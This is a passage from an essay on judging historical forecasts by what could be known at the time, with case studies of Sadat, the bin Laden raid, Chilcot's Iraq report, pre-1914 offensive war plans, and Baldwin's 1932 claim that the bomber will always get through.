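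He saw the same pattern in studies of surprise attacks, where governments had often followed their own rules well but misjudged what kind of conflict they were in. A critic who calls such a government careless may conclude that it should have followed the rules more carefully, which would not have helped.

### Whether anyone knew better

Some questions are harder to forecast than others, so Friedman and Zeckhauser use what they call relative foresight. They compare a leader's forecast with those of other people who considered the same question with similar information. Since everyone faced the same question, nobody gets a better score just for having an easier one.

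Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples include Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who attacked Israel in 1973. Most of his advisers thought Egypt couldn't force concessions from a stronger enemy, and Sadat dismissed his war minister for refusing to plan the attack. Sadat believed that capturing a fairly small piece of Israeli-occupied territory would make negotiations possible, and Friedman and Zeckhauser judge that he foresaw the results better than his advisers did. According to one account, he put the chance of success as high as 30%. That estimate would score 0.49, which looks poor for a plan that worked, but an adviser who gave it 10% would score a worse 0.81.

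Relative foresight can also count against someone whose decision succeeded. Before the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, officials disagreed about how likely he was to be living in the compound they had found. Estimates ranged from 40% to 95%, and most were around 70% or 80%. President Obama called it fifty-fifty. Bin Laden was there, so Obama's estimate scores 0.25, worse than the average of 0.15. The reverse is true of the 2009 surge, in which Obama sent 30,000 more troops to Afghanistan. Many people consider the surge a failure, but Obama had been more doubtful about it than his military advisers, which counts in favor of his foresight.

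A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a prediction was good. If someone correctly gives a policy a 75% chance of success and the typical adviser says 50%, the policy will still fail a quarter of the time, and the adviser will then look more accurate. Fifty-fifty may have been a reasonable estimate given the evidence about bin Laden. Obama may also have understated his confidence to protect himself if the raid went wrong.

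One way to judge an old prediction fairly is to ask whether informed contemporaries disagreed with it, using evidence available to everyone. If they did, the author probably could have known better. For example, a critic of the generals of 1914 might cite Jan Bloch, a Polish banker who had warned that modern firepower would produce a deadlock.

But finding one person who turned out to be right isn't enough. If 20 writers each choose at random among four possible outcomes of a war, the chance that at least one of them is right is more than 99%. A critic who singles out a dissenter for being right is still relying on hindsight, so the critic also has to examine the dissenter's reasons and other predictions, and count the dissenters who were wrong.

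The author may have been careless even if nobody dissented, because a whole profession can share a mistake. Fischhoff noted that governments sometimes set up several groups of analysts to get independent opinions, but the groups may all start from the same assumptions. Colleagues may also shun a devil's advocate who takes the job seriously. In other cases people disagreed, but not where a historian would look. Sadat kept the early planning from his National Defense Council because he knew his security team overwhelmingly considered the idea infeasible. Someone who read only the council's minutes from those months could easily miss how much opposition there was.

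A critic of a decision also needs to show that a better-supported alternative was available. Choosing something that will probably fail can be reasonable if success would be valuable enough. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare a 60% chance of winning $10 with a 20% chance of winning $100. The second bet fails four times out of five, but it is worth $20 on average, while the first is worth only $6. The alternative also has to be one that people could have chosen, so a plan that required money or weapons nobody had doesn't count.

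Friedman and Zeckhauser doubt that anyone can settle most such comparisons objectively. To show that President Johnson was wrong to send combat troops to Vietnam, for example, a critic would need to estimate four things that reasonable people can disagree about: the chance that escalation would save South Vietnam, what the war would cost, the chance that defeat would bring communist uprisings elsewhere, and how much those uprisings would hurt the United States.

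This is a good argument for modesty about grand strategy, but some comparisons require much less. If two plans required the same resources and the evidence clearly favored one of them, the critic doesn't need to put a value on victory. If a few days of staff work would have tested an assumption on which a whole campaign depended, skipping the test is hard to defend.

### Warnings that people act on

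A self-defeating warning is a prediction that leads people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst in the spring floods. The town reinforces the dam, the floods come, and the dam holds. Anyone who says that the warning failed, or that it worked, is making an assumption about whether the dam would have held without the repairs. Nobody can check that assumption, because the town can't repeat the same spring without them.

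The engineer predicted that the dam would burst if the town did nothing. The town acted, so the condition wasn't met and the forecast can't be given a Brier score. The evidence for it could still have been strong or weak.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, since anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it. But a critic can check some of the claim by asking whether anyone acted because of the warning, whether they finished in time, and whether what they did could have prevented this particular disaster. If the town only printed leaflets, the warning didn't save the dam. If the town reinforced the dam, the critic can ask what cracks the builders found, or look at similar dams nearby that nobody repaired. If most of those burst, the engineer was probably right. If they all held, the danger was probably smaller than the engineer thought, although the repairs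 might still have been a sensible precaution.

Ikani and colleagues argue that, for most threats, deciding what officials should have done requires reasoning about what would otherwise have happened. Some predictions about an event are easier to check than others. The Bush administration first estimated that invading Iraq would cost $50 billion, which Friedman and Zeckhauser say was too low by a factor of almost 100. Critics can compare that estimate with what the government spent. To decide whether the invasion made the United States safer, they would also need to know what Saddam Hussein would have done if he had stayed in power.

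### What would still count as a failure

A sympathetic historian might seem able to use these allowances to excuse any failed prediction, by arguing that the claim was vague, the evidence was mixed, most colleagues agreed, or the warning may have prevented the disaster. Fischhoff recommended being as charitable as possible to our predecessors, and people who have made serious mistakes stand to benefit from that charity.

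According to Civil Service World's *Chilcot Iraq report*, former British prime minister Tony Blair told the official inquiry into the Iraq War that hindsight made it easy to say his government had paid too little attention to planning for the aftermath, but that "at the time, of course, we could not know that".

Chilcot (2016), the inquiry's chairman, rejected this defense in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*: "We do not agree that hindsight is required." The risks of internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity in Iraq had been explicitly identified before the invasion, and ministers had known that the American plans were inadequate. Chilcot applied the foresight standard by judging the government on what it knew in 2003.

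By this standard, some of Blair's errors are more excusable than others. He had some excuse for believing that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, because the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, was still telling him so on March 17, 2003, just before the invasion. He had less excuse for presenting the threat to the public with such certainty. The intelligence hadn't established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing such weapons, though Chilcot also blamed the committee for not making that clear to him. Chilcot thought somebody should have challenged the assessments. He also found that Britain and its allies could have adapted the existing policy of containing Iraq and continued it for some time instead of invading.

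Chilcot also knew how the war had gone, and he could easily have emphasized the warnings that came true. Blair had also received a warning that an invasion might put Iraq's weapons into the hands of terrorists, a danger that depended largely on stockpiles Iraq turned out not to have. A list of neglected warnings is therefore weak evidence by itself. The criticism of the planning is stronger, because the government could have prepared for the known risks without knowing which would occur.

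So an error can survive every allowance and still deserve the label "failure". To call a forecast a failure, it is enough to show that its author was certain or nearly certain of something that proved false, in the sense the author intended. This holds even if the author had a good excuse. To show that the author also judged badly, a critic needs something more, which could be any of these:

- The author had strong evidence against the claim, or could easily have obtained it, and ignored it.
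- Well-informed contemporaries reached a better answer from the same evidence, for reasons that were sound at the time.
- The author claimed much more certainty than the evidence allowed.
- Strong new evidence came in against the forecast, and the author didn't change it.
- Someone proposed an affordable alternative with better support, and the decision-makers rejected it without seriously examining it.

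A critic can look for all of these in documents from before the outcome. If the documents are missing or don't settle the matter, the fairest verdict may be that the forecast was wrong, but that nobody knows whether its author should have done better.

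## Was the pre-1914 preference for the offensive unreasonable?

Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary all attacked in August 1914, and by the middle of September most of their attacks had failed. Critics usually say their generals should have foreseen this. But the generals and their governments made several different judgments: how troops should attack, what the opening campaigns could achieve, how long the war would last, and whether to fight it at all. A good excuse for one of these judgments may not apply to the others.

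### The case against the generals

Van Evera argues that faster-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had the advantage. He says they should have learned otherwise from four wars: the American Civil War, the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, the Boer War of 1899–1902 and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05.

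Some of the reasoning he quotes was bad. Ferdinand Foch, who would command the Allied armies in 1918, thought he could prove mathematically that better firearms help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000.

But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch left out that attackers have to cross open ground while defenders shoot from cover. Suppose that one in 100 of the defenders' bullets hits somebody, compared with one in 1,000 of the attackers' bullets, and that the attackers need ten minutes to reach the trench. If every man fires one shot a minute, the attackers lose about 100 men on the way. At ten shots a minute, they lose about 900, because the crossing still takes ten minutes. These hit rates are invented, but an officer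 could have done the same calculation before the war.

Van Evera's quotations prove that prominent people held such views, but they can't show how common the views were or how much they influenced the war plans.

Jack Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, tried to explain why armies chose plans that the evidence counted against. He thought that attacking served their institutional interests. An attacker can plan a campaign in advance, while a defender has to improvise. The promise of a short, victorious war raises an army's prestige and budget, and a large offensive leaves diplomats with little to do. These interests mattered most where civilians had little control over the army.

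In Germany, the General Staff treated war planning as its own business. The elder Helmuth von Moltke, who had won the wars of 1866 and 1870, came to favor a defensive strategy with troops divided between east and west. The staff refused to consider this strategy after Alfred von Schlieffen took charge in 1891. According to Snyder, the staff rigged a war game. Games around 1900 had shown that a small German force could hold off a French attack. But in 1912, when the staff tested a plan to attack Russia first, it gave the French side Belgian and Dutch troops and left too few Germans to stop them.

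In France, Republican politicians stopped trusting the army's officers after the Dreyfus affair, in which the army wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason. They cut military service to two years and wanted reservists to do more. Politicians and officers agreed that short-service troops could defend but that only well-trained professionals could attack, so an officer who wanted longer service had a reason to argue that France must attack. In 1911 the French commander, General Michel, proposed to hold a line along the Belgian border with the help of reservists. Joffre and other senior generals had him dismissed, and Joffre took his place. In 1913 the army regained the third year of service.

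Russia's generals disagreed about whom to attack. Yuri Danilov of the general staff wanted to invade Germany, while Mikhail Alekseev and most of the regional commanders wanted to invade Austria-Hungary. No civilian had the authority to choose between them, so around 1912 Russia adopted both plans, without enough troops for either.

Snyder's account explains the timing well, since France and Russia had more cautious plans until about 1910. But a motive for believing something isn't evidence that it is false. French officers who wanted longer service may still have been right that France needed to attack.

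### What the earlier wars showed

In all four of Van Evera's wars, defenders behind earthworks inflicted terrible losses on their attackers, but the side that invaded the other's territory won. The Union army eventually took Petersburg, Russia beat the Turks, Britain conquered the Boer republics, and Japan beat Russia. A staff officer in 1910 could reasonably have concluded that attackers suffered very heavy losses but that the side that kept attacking usually won.

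The Russo-Japanese War was the most recent of the four, and European armies had sent observers. The Japanese lost nearly 60,000 men killed and wounded to capture the Russian fortress of Port Arthur. According to an article by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the historian and retired British general Jonathan Bailey found that the observers had noticed almost every tactical lesson of the war. But the observers disagreed about what they had seen. Some reported that the defense was powerful, others that defenders would always give way eventually to a determined attacker.

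Bailey considers the second conclusion superficial. The Japanese succeeded only where Russian morale had collapsed, and heavy losses taught them to use tactics closer to those of the German assault troops of 1917 than to the tactics of 1914. A French study of the time had also concluded that even brave troops willing to accept any losses could hardly break through a front protected by powerful weapons and field defenses.

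The evidence was mixed about whether the attacker or the defender would win a war, but much clearer that men who advanced over open ground without enough support would suffer heavy losses.

Antulio Echevarria (2002) argues in *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* that military thinkers before the war understood this. In *Tomorrow's Army* (Echevarria, 1998), he called crossing the "deadly zone" quickly the central tactical problem of a century earlier. In his view, believers in the offensive spirit thought soldiers needed more morale because the new weapons had made battle so much worse, not because morale alone could overcome firepower. Van Evera cites as an example of mystical thinking a British statement that modern conditions had "enormously increased the value of moral quality", but it could easily mean the same thing.

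Armies changed their equipment as well. *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Oliver Stein's article for the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, describes how the Germans reacted to the fighting in Manchuria by giving their field army much more heavy artillery to destroy strong defensive positions and by issuing new infantry regulations in 1906. Stein still thinks that a cult of the offensive took hold in Germany and elsewhere. German military leaders disagreed about how long a war would last, but they agreed on the need for a powerful offensive. The officers probably understood the danger but overestimated how much training and artillery could reduce it.

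### Allies who could be helped only by attacking

A defensive plan protects a country's own territory but may do nothing for the country's allies. Scott Sagan (1986), in *1914 Revisited*, argued that critics of the "cult of the offensive" had neglected this. Russia had no border with Serbia, so it could relieve the Serbs only by attacking Austria-Hungary. France could help Russia by attacking Germany, and Germany could help Austria-Hungary by attacking Russia. If a strong state's enemies had all stayed behind their own borders, it could have fought them one at a time. Sagan pointed to 1938 and 1939, when France had a defensive strategy and could do little for its allies in eastern Europe.

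David Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, defends Joffre in a similar way. Joffre attacked to pin down German troops while the Russians advanced in the east. He didn't expect his first offensives to decide the war, and Plan XVII, the French war plan, left him several options.

The alliance argument doesn't explain Germany's offensive plan well. The plan sent most of the army west, and Austria-Hungary complained about how little help it would get against Russia. If Germany had mainly wanted to protect its ally, it should have attacked Russia first.

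France has a better case, but not a complete one. If most of the German army was coming to France anyway, the French could tie it down by either defending or attacking. They couldn't be sure it was coming, since Germany kept a plan for a large deployment in the east until 1913. But this uncertainty was a reason to wait and see where the Germans went, then attack if they had gone east.

Russia had the strongest reason to attack quickly, because France might otherwise fall. That would justify invading Germany, but not launching two offensives at once with too few troops for either.

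### Germany's two-front problem

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. The Russian army needed about two months to deploy fully, so for a few weeks Germany would face only one enemy at full strength. In a December 1905 memorandum, Schlieffen proposed to use this time to march through Belgium and the Netherlands, around the French border forts, and destroy the French army about forty days after mobilization. The troops would then go east. Schlieffen's staff thought geography ruled out a similarly quick victory over Russia.

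This left about three weeks to move an army across Germany and deal with anything that went wrong. The staff foresaw many problems, including difficult supply, too few troops, and the risk that invading Belgium might bring in new enemies. According to Snyder, Schlieffen's own war games showed that the French could defeat the attack by moving troops by rail, which is what Joffre did in September 1914. Some of these problems appear in the early versions of the plan but not in the later ones, although nobody had solved them.

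The situation also changed after Schlieffen wrote. In 1905 Russia was weak from defeat and revolution, but from about 1910 German intelligence could see that it was able to mobilize faster. The younger Moltke, who succeeded Schlieffen in 1906, strengthened the defenses of Alsace-Lorraine and East Prussia and took the Netherlands out of the plan, but he kept the quick attack on France.

Sagan thinks Germany's 1914 war plan had many merits and came very close to succeeding. He mainly blames its failure on Moltke's decision to pull forces back to protect Alsace-Lorraine. Stein blames poor communication, too few divisions and exhausted troops. If Stein is right, the planners are more to blame, because the staff had known for years that it was short of troops.

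### How long did they expect the war to last?

Lieber (2007) argues in *The New History of World War I and What It Means* that German leaders started the war to dominate Europe and did so "with eyes wide open", aware that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He rejects, in Germany's case, the familiar claim that the leaders of 1914 expected to be home by Christmas.

Lieber's article relies heavily on the historian Stig Förster, whose study of the German General Staff and the short-war illusion appeared in 1995. The elder Moltke thought another quick victory like that of 1870 was extremely unlikely, and in 1890 he told the German parliament that the next war might last seven years or even thirty. Senior officers on later staffs wrote in internal documents that if they didn't win quickly, they would face a long and enormously expensive war of attrition. The younger Moltke left the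 Netherlands neutral partly so that Germany could import goods through it during a blockade, which would hardly have mattered in a two-month war.

Morgan-Owen extends the argument to the other powers. In Britain, Lord Kitchener expected at least three years of war and began raising a mass army that couldn't be ready before 1915. The Admiralty requisitioned millions of tons of merchant shipping and ordered warships that would not enter service until mid-1915. He writes that even the phrase "over by Christmas" became popular as a criticism of men who had not yet enlisted.

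There is also evidence for the older view. Van Evera quotes the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin, who reported during the July 1914 crisis that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. According to Stein, Schlieffen was convinced that this could be done, and many officers believed that a war between armies of millions had to be short. When the younger Moltke asked for long-term stockpiles, the Prussian War Ministry blocked him. Its officials assumed that modern economies were so delicate that whoever lost the first battles would give up.

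The two sets of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Someone can plan for a short war because they fear a long one, and beating France in four weeks would not necessarily have ended the war with Russia and Britain.

Snyder answered Lieber in a published exchange, *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008). Snyder's 1984 article was already consistent with much of the new evidence, since it described a staff that knew its plan had weaknesses. In its account, the officers were so convinced they needed a quick victory that they stopped asking whether they could get one. Lieber thinks they knew they might not get one and wanted the war anyway. The two therefore disagree more about the officers' motives than about what the officers knew.

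Lieber also claims that Germany had no "bold operational blueprint for quick victory", but the evidence for this claim is thinner. Few original planning documents survived the Second World War, though the historian Gerhard Ritter found Schlieffen's memorandum in the 1950s. In 1999 Terence Zuber, a former American army officer, used records from East German archives to argue that the Schlieffen Plan was never a real war plan. The memorandum included units that didn't exist, and after Schlieffen's death it went to his daughters. Zuber thinks Schlieffen wrote it to persuade the government to pay for a bigger army.

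Historians argued for years over Zuber's conclusion about the Schlieffen Plan. Many rejected it, though the dispute brought new sources to light. The articles Zuber lists in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* include his own "The Schlieffen Plan was an Orphan" and Gerhard Gross's "There Was a Schlieffen Plan". Zuber says that no war game ever tested the plan, while Snyder cites games in which the French used their railways to defeat a German offensive.

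Schlieffen's memorandum, which may have been a request for money as well as a plan, is fairly good evidence of the campaign he would have liked to fight in 1905 but weak evidence of what Moltke expected in 1914.

### The banker who disagreed

Jan Bloch, the Polish banker who had warned of a deadlock, published his six-volume study of future war in 1898, covering both the new weapons and the cost of using them. He told the British journalist W. T. Stead that everybody would be entrenched in the next war, and that a soldier would need his spade as much as his rifle. This was one of the best predictions anyone made about the Western Front.

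Bloch also made less accurate predictions. He thought that war between great powers might become impossible, because mobilization would take workers out of the factories and destroy international credit. But governments borrowed, printed money, found other workers and kept fighting for more than four years. He also expected "a catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations" (quoted by Morgan-Owen). The war did bring down the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires, but the British and French governments survived it.

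Bloch and the Prussian War Ministry made much the same economic mistake in thinking that a modern economy couldn't withstand a long war. Bloch took this as a reason not to fight, while the ministry took it as a reason not to stockpile. A reader who accepted Bloch's whole argument could therefore have expected a short war.

Officers had some reasonable objections to Bloch. He died in 1902, before Japan beat an army with trenches and machine guns, so he never explained how that could happen. They could also say that he underestimated how well armies would adapt, for example by using more heavy artillery. But his being a banker was not a good reason to ignore him, since the elder Moltke and the French study of Manchuria had raised similar concerns. Bloch's record was mixed, but he was right about firepower for sound reasons and not just by luck.

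### What the attacks achieved

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| France into Lorraine and the Ardennes, August 1914 | The Germans drove the French back. By the usual estimate, about 27,000 French soldiers died on August 22 alone |
| Germany through Belgium into France, August–September 1914 | The Germans came within about 30 miles of Paris, lost the Battle of the Marne and retreated some 40 miles or more. They kept most of Belgium and all or part of ten French departments |
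| Russia into East Prussia, August 1914 | The Germans surrounded a Russian army at Tannenberg and took about 90,000 prisoners |
| Russia into Austrian Galicia, August–September 1914 | The Russians won, and took the city of Lemberg and most of eastern Galicia |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary against Russia, from May 1915 | They captured Warsaw and pushed the Russians back as much as 300 miles by the autumn |
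| Germany in France, from March 1918 | The Germans advanced up to 40 miles, but lost hundreds of thousands of men and did not break the Allied armies |
| The Allies in France and Belgium, from August 1918 | They drove the Germans back until the armistice in November |

The French attack of August 1914 was a disaster by any measure. The German one is harder to classify. It failed to defeat France, and it brought Britain into the war. But it also gave Germany a large part of France's coal and iron. For most of the next four years the Allies had to attack to get this territory back, while the Germans defended it from trenches. Germany's opening offensive thus put it in a position to benefit from the strength of the defense. (Specialists still disagree about whether the Marne could have gone the other way.)

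From the end of 1914 until March 1918, no attack in the west moved the front by more than about ten miles. Most people have this period in mind when they say the defense had the advantage. In the east, the front was roughly twice as long and the armies had fewer men per mile, so attackers could more easily find or make a gap. By 1918 armies in the west had learned to coordinate artillery, infantry, tanks and aircraft, and the front there began to move again.

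Sagan pointed out that calling a whole period offense-dominant or defense-dominant is misleading. A better measure is how much stronger the attacker has to be to win a particular battle. The weapons of 1914 raised that requirement a lot, but they didn't make successful attacks impossible. Someone who predicted in 1913 that attackers could still win wars was right about the east and, in the end, about the west, but the prediction that they could beat another great power quickly and with few losses was wrong nearly everywhere.

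### Separate verdicts

The criticism of tactics is largely fair, because many armies had the relevant evidence and didn't act on it. The Modern War Institute article describes a dispute in the British army over indirect fire, in which guns shoot from behind cover at targets their crews can't see. Younger officers had learned from the war in Manchuria how well this worked and wanted to adopt it, but senior officers such as John Headlam stopped them.

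At Le Cateau on August 26, 1914, Headlam placed his guns in the open, between 50 and 200 meters from the infantry's front line. When two battery commanders moved their guns under cover, he ordered them back. After eight hours of bombardment, the British had lost the battle. Headlam later wrote the artillery's official history, in which he described indirect fire before 1914 as impractical. Criticizing him doesn't require hindsight, because his younger colleagues had reached a better conclusion from the same evidence.

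Still, bad doctrine did not cause all the losses. The historian Michael Howard thought the worst ones came from inexperience and the difficulty of combining fire and movement on such a scale. Armies could have trained harder for this in peacetime, but probably not enough to avoid very heavy losses.

The campaign plans were only partly reasonable. The need to help allies was a good reason to attack at some point, but not to launch the particular attacks the generals chose. Until 1911, France had planned a more moderate counteroffensive, which would have let it see where the Germans were going before it attacked. Russia could have concentrated on one enemy. Neither alternative needed more troops, and each country gave its alternative up largely because of quarrels that had little to do with the enemy.

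The German plan is the hardest of the three to judge, because every option was bad. Standing on the defensive in the west might have meant a long war against two countries that together could raise more men. But the staff's own war games suggested that Germany could hold the western border, and Russia's faster mobilization had undermined the plan's timetable. By the foresight standard, Moltke was justified in gambling on a plan that might fail, but he and his colleagues were much less justified in having stopped comparing it with other options.

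Several leading soldiers expected a long war or thought one quite possible, contrary to the common story that everyone expected a short one. Governments can fairly be criticized for preparing so little for a long war. The Prussian War Ministry, like the British ministers who neglected planning for Iraq after the invasion, had been warned and didn't need to be certain the warning was right to act on it. Its officials could have seen that a war might outlast the ammunition without knowing how long it would last.

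Van Evera thought that the cult of the offensive helped cause the decision to go to war by making delay look dangerous. Joffre told the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. But Snyder notes that the armies assembled well behind their borders so that a surprise attack couldn't overwhelm them, and he doubts that anybody thought two days would decide the war. According to Lieber's article, German military leaders welcomed the news that Russia was mobilizing because it would make their own war look defensive.

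Offense-defense theory also needs evidence from cases other than 1914. That year's events inspired much of the theory, and Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, warn against testing a theory on a case that helped to inspire it.

In the introduction to *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Jervis observes that the debate about the war's causes would be very different if the war had ended quickly. He also notes that critics can blame a government whatever it expected. They can say that an optimistic government badly misjudged the situation, or that a pessimistic one knew a catastrophe was coming and should have tried harder to prevent it.

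The second criticism is more serious because it rests on what the leaders believed at the time. It also means that Lieber's evidence clears the Germans of one charge but supports a worse one. They could reply that Russia would soon be too strong to fight. In December 1912 Moltke said of war, "the sooner, the better", and the staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Germany would have no prospect of victory. Jervis thinks such fears were not unreasonable. Stephen Schuker, another contributor to the forum, replies that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile.

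Marc Trachtenberg argues in the same forum that French and Russian leaders also thought in terms of fighting before it was too late. Dale Copeland answers that they preferred peace and mobilized only because they believed Germany had made war unavoidable. Some Germans had doubted that anyone was about to attack them. According to Van Evera, Foreign Secretary Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter said in 1910 that nobody else would start a war if Germany didn't. He said this before the worst of the Russian rearmament, so it doesn't settle the matter.

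Even if it was reasonable to fear how strong Russia would be by 1917, that would not have made a European war in 1914 the best response. The decision for war is probably the hardest to excuse of the choices made before and during that summer, and it may have depended least on misjudging the balance between attack and defense.

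## Did the bomber get through?

The trench deadlock that followed the offensives of 1914 made bombers attractive, because they could fly over the front line and attack the enemy's cities. According to *The Next War in the Air* (2009), by the historian Brett Holman, several writers began to argue during the First World War that a sudden, intense bombardment could quickly knock Britain out of a war. Holman calls this the theory of the knock-out blow. A post on his blog Airminded, *It’s that quote again — I* (2019), quotes a 1925 version by the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who imagined simultaneous attacks on London, Manchester, Birmingham and half a dozen other centers. Liddell Hart suggested that "the general will to resist" would vanish.

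Writers often use Baldwin's sentence to sum up this theory, but the sentence, taken literally, covers only a small part of the theory. A bomber can get through without hitting anything important, and bombs can wreck a city without making its people give up.

### A speech for disarmament

Baldwin spoke at the end of a debate on a Labour motion for an immediate and substantial reduction of armaments, while a disarmament conference was meeting in Geneva. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he objected to most of the proposals discussed at the conference. He doubted that a ban on bombing would survive a war, and he said that if governments limited the size of aircraft, scientists would develop a powerful bomb the size of a walnut. He thought the world should abolish its air forces if it could. But because airliners could also carry bombs, he thought the countries with air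 forces, along with Germany, would first have to find a way to control civil aviation.

The claim about the bomber was a premise of this argument. If fighters could have protected cities, abolishing air forces would have been much less urgent, so Baldwin had reason to state the claim strongly. Airminded finds a slender hope in the speech, but asks why a government that Baldwin largely controlled didn't do more for similar proposals at Geneva. Baldwin later pointed to a British draft convention that would have abolished military aircraft if someone found a way to supervise civil ones. Labour's Clement Attlee replied that British reservations had wrecked the proposals to abolish bombing.

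The premise was roughly right in 1932. The editors' introduction to *The Air Threat* (Baldwin, 1932), a reprint of the speech, also states that there was as yet no effective defense against air attack. The Hawker Hart, a British light bomber, could fly at about 185 miles an hour, slightly faster than the Bristol Bulldog, one of the standard British fighters. The Bulldog needed about 15 minutes to climb to 20,000 feet, the height at which Baldwin expected bombers to fly. A bomber as fast as the Hart could cover the roughly 50 miles from the coast to London in 16 minutes. If the alarm came only when the bombers crossed the coast, the fighters would have almost no time to find them.

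Baldwin left out some contrary evidence in 1932. In 1934 he told the Commons that in the last German raid on London in the First World War, 60% of the raiders had turned back at the coast, and the defenders had destroyed more than a quarter of the rest. On those figures, at most 30 of every 100 bombers would reach the city and get home. Under the foresight standard, nobody can blame Baldwin for failing to predict radar, but these figures were as available to him in 1932 as in 1934, and they suggest that defenders could inflict heavy losses on bombers. He could have replied that bombers had become faster since 1918.

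### What "always" meant

In July 1934 the government proposed to expand the Royal Air Force (RAF) from 844 aircraft to 1,304 over five years. According to Airminded, Lord Ponsonby, who led Labour in the House of Lords, quoted Baldwin's sentence in arguing against the plan.

In Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1934), Baldwin still held that a bomber would always get through, but he now explained that "some will always get through". He argued that a stronger air force would make attacks harder, until the enemy had to ask whether they were worthwhile. He compared bombers to submarines. No naval authority would promise that a submarine would never sink a food ship, but nobody concluded that Britain should do without cruisers.

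Attlee rejected this. He had heard the 1932 speech and had "not the slightest doubt" that Baldwin meant effective defense was practically impossible. Attlee had a good case, because Baldwin's calculation about cubic miles of cloud implies that nearly all the bombers would get through. Baldwin also admitted in 1934 that he had put the point in that form to attract attention, in a speech too short for full explanations. So Baldwin probably believed that some bombers would get through, but his listeners could fairly conclude that he thought defense was hopeless.

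In March 1936, an MP asked Baldwin, by then prime minister, whether improvements in defense had "falsified" his statement. According to Hansard's *air defence*, he replied that "valuable progress has been made", declined to give details, and avoided saying whether he had changed his mind. British scientists had been working on radar in secret for a year, so if he had changed his mind, he couldn't have explained why without revealing the secret.

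### Doubts before the war

Holman searched the British Newspaper Archive, which consists mostly of provincial and local papers, for the phrase "the bomber will always get through". It appeared only five times in 1932 and 34 times in 1938, the peak year, when the word "bomber" appeared 6,031 times. He found nobody quoting the phrase to question it before 1937.

Airminded's *It's that quote again — III* describes the first doubts about Baldwin's claim that the bomber would always get through. In February 1937 the physicist Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, ran for Parliament on the issue of air defense and refused to accept the claim. He lost, with 24% of the vote. The same month, the Northern Daily Mail suggested that Baldwin had probably meant only that some bombers would get through.

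In early 1938 most people who quoted the phrase still treated it as obviously true. That November the air minister, Kingsley Wood, said there had perhaps been a tendency to overstate it, and at least nine articles quoted him. In January 1939 his predecessor, Lord Swinton, said it might have been partly true in 1932 but was "entirely untrue today". Airminded's *It’s that quote again — IV* found very few people still willing to defend it by that summer. This surprised Holman, who had written in a book that the new skepticism hadn't had time to spread from specialists to the wider public before the war.

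His survey is fairly good evidence that doubts about the phrase don't come only from hindsight, since Germany had not yet bombed Britain in the new war. But the numbers are small, and ministers responsible for air defense had a motive to sound confident. People could also reject the phrase and still be afraid. Clapson (2019) writes in *The Emerging Terror* that by the end of the 1930s most people in Britain and across Europe knew about air raid precautions or were taking part in them.

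Some of the skeptics were also badly wrong. The journalist Leonard Mosley wrote in March 1939 that the enemy would be lucky if one heavy bomber in ten got within thirty miles of its objective. Sholto Douglas, a senior RAF officer, made a better forecast a month before the war, in a speech reported in the Manawatu Times' *Some Bombers Will Get Through* (1939). He said that a fair proportion of the bombers would probably reach their targets, especially in favorable weather, and that no fighter force could put up an impenetrable barrier. The fighters were there to inflict losses that the Germans would find hard to replace, forcing them to attack on a smaller scale. Baldwin had said almost the same thing in 1934, and the air force was planning for a modest version of his slogan while newspapers were making fun of it.

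### Did the fear help to build the defenses?

Baldwin's warning may have been partly self-defeating, if fear of the bomber led Britain to build the radar stations and fighters that kept the warning from coming true.

There is reasonable evidence for this. In 1934 A. P. Rowe, an Air Ministry official, went through the ministry's files on air defense and found little sign of scientific work. He warned that Britain was likely to lose any war that started within ten years unless science could help. That August Lindemann wrote to The Times to complain that speakers in the Commons debate on air expansion had assumed nothing could stop bombers. He thought it very unlikely that no defense was possible and wanted a serious effort to find one.

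The ministry appointed a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard, which began work in January 1935. Officials asked the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. He calculated that they could not, but that they might reveal an aircraft's position, and in February he detected a bomber flying near a BBC transmitter. By 1940 a chain of coastal stations could detect high-flying aircraft up to 100 miles away. Bombers at 250 miles an hour needed 24 minutes to cover that distance, and a Spitfire could climb to 20,000 feet in less than ten. The fighters now had time to get into position, and controllers could direct them toward the raid by radio.

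So people acted on the fear, finished in time, and built something capable of changing the result. It is harder to show that they would not have built it without the fear. Germany and the United States also developed radar in the 1930s, partly for ships. The fear probably had more influence on how Britain used radar, since the RAF built a system of telephone lines and control rooms around the problem of finding bombers quickly.

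Fear of the bomber also moved British policy in the opposite direction. If the only defense was offense, it made sense to buy bombers, and the RAF gave them priority for most of the decade. In late 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister responsible for coordinating defense, pushed for more fighters instead, partly because they were cheaper.

Baldwin deserves only some of the credit for the defenses. People had been afraid of bombing long before he spoke, and the newspapers didn't quote him often. Lindemann's letter is probably the best link between Baldwin's argument and the search for a defense, because Lindemann was responding to a debate in which both parties had accepted Baldwin's claim.

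### Five claims and what happened to them

Baldwin's sentence and the knock-out blow theory together contain at least five claims:

- Some bombers will reach their targets.
- The attacking air force will be able to bear its losses.
- The bombs will hit things that matter.
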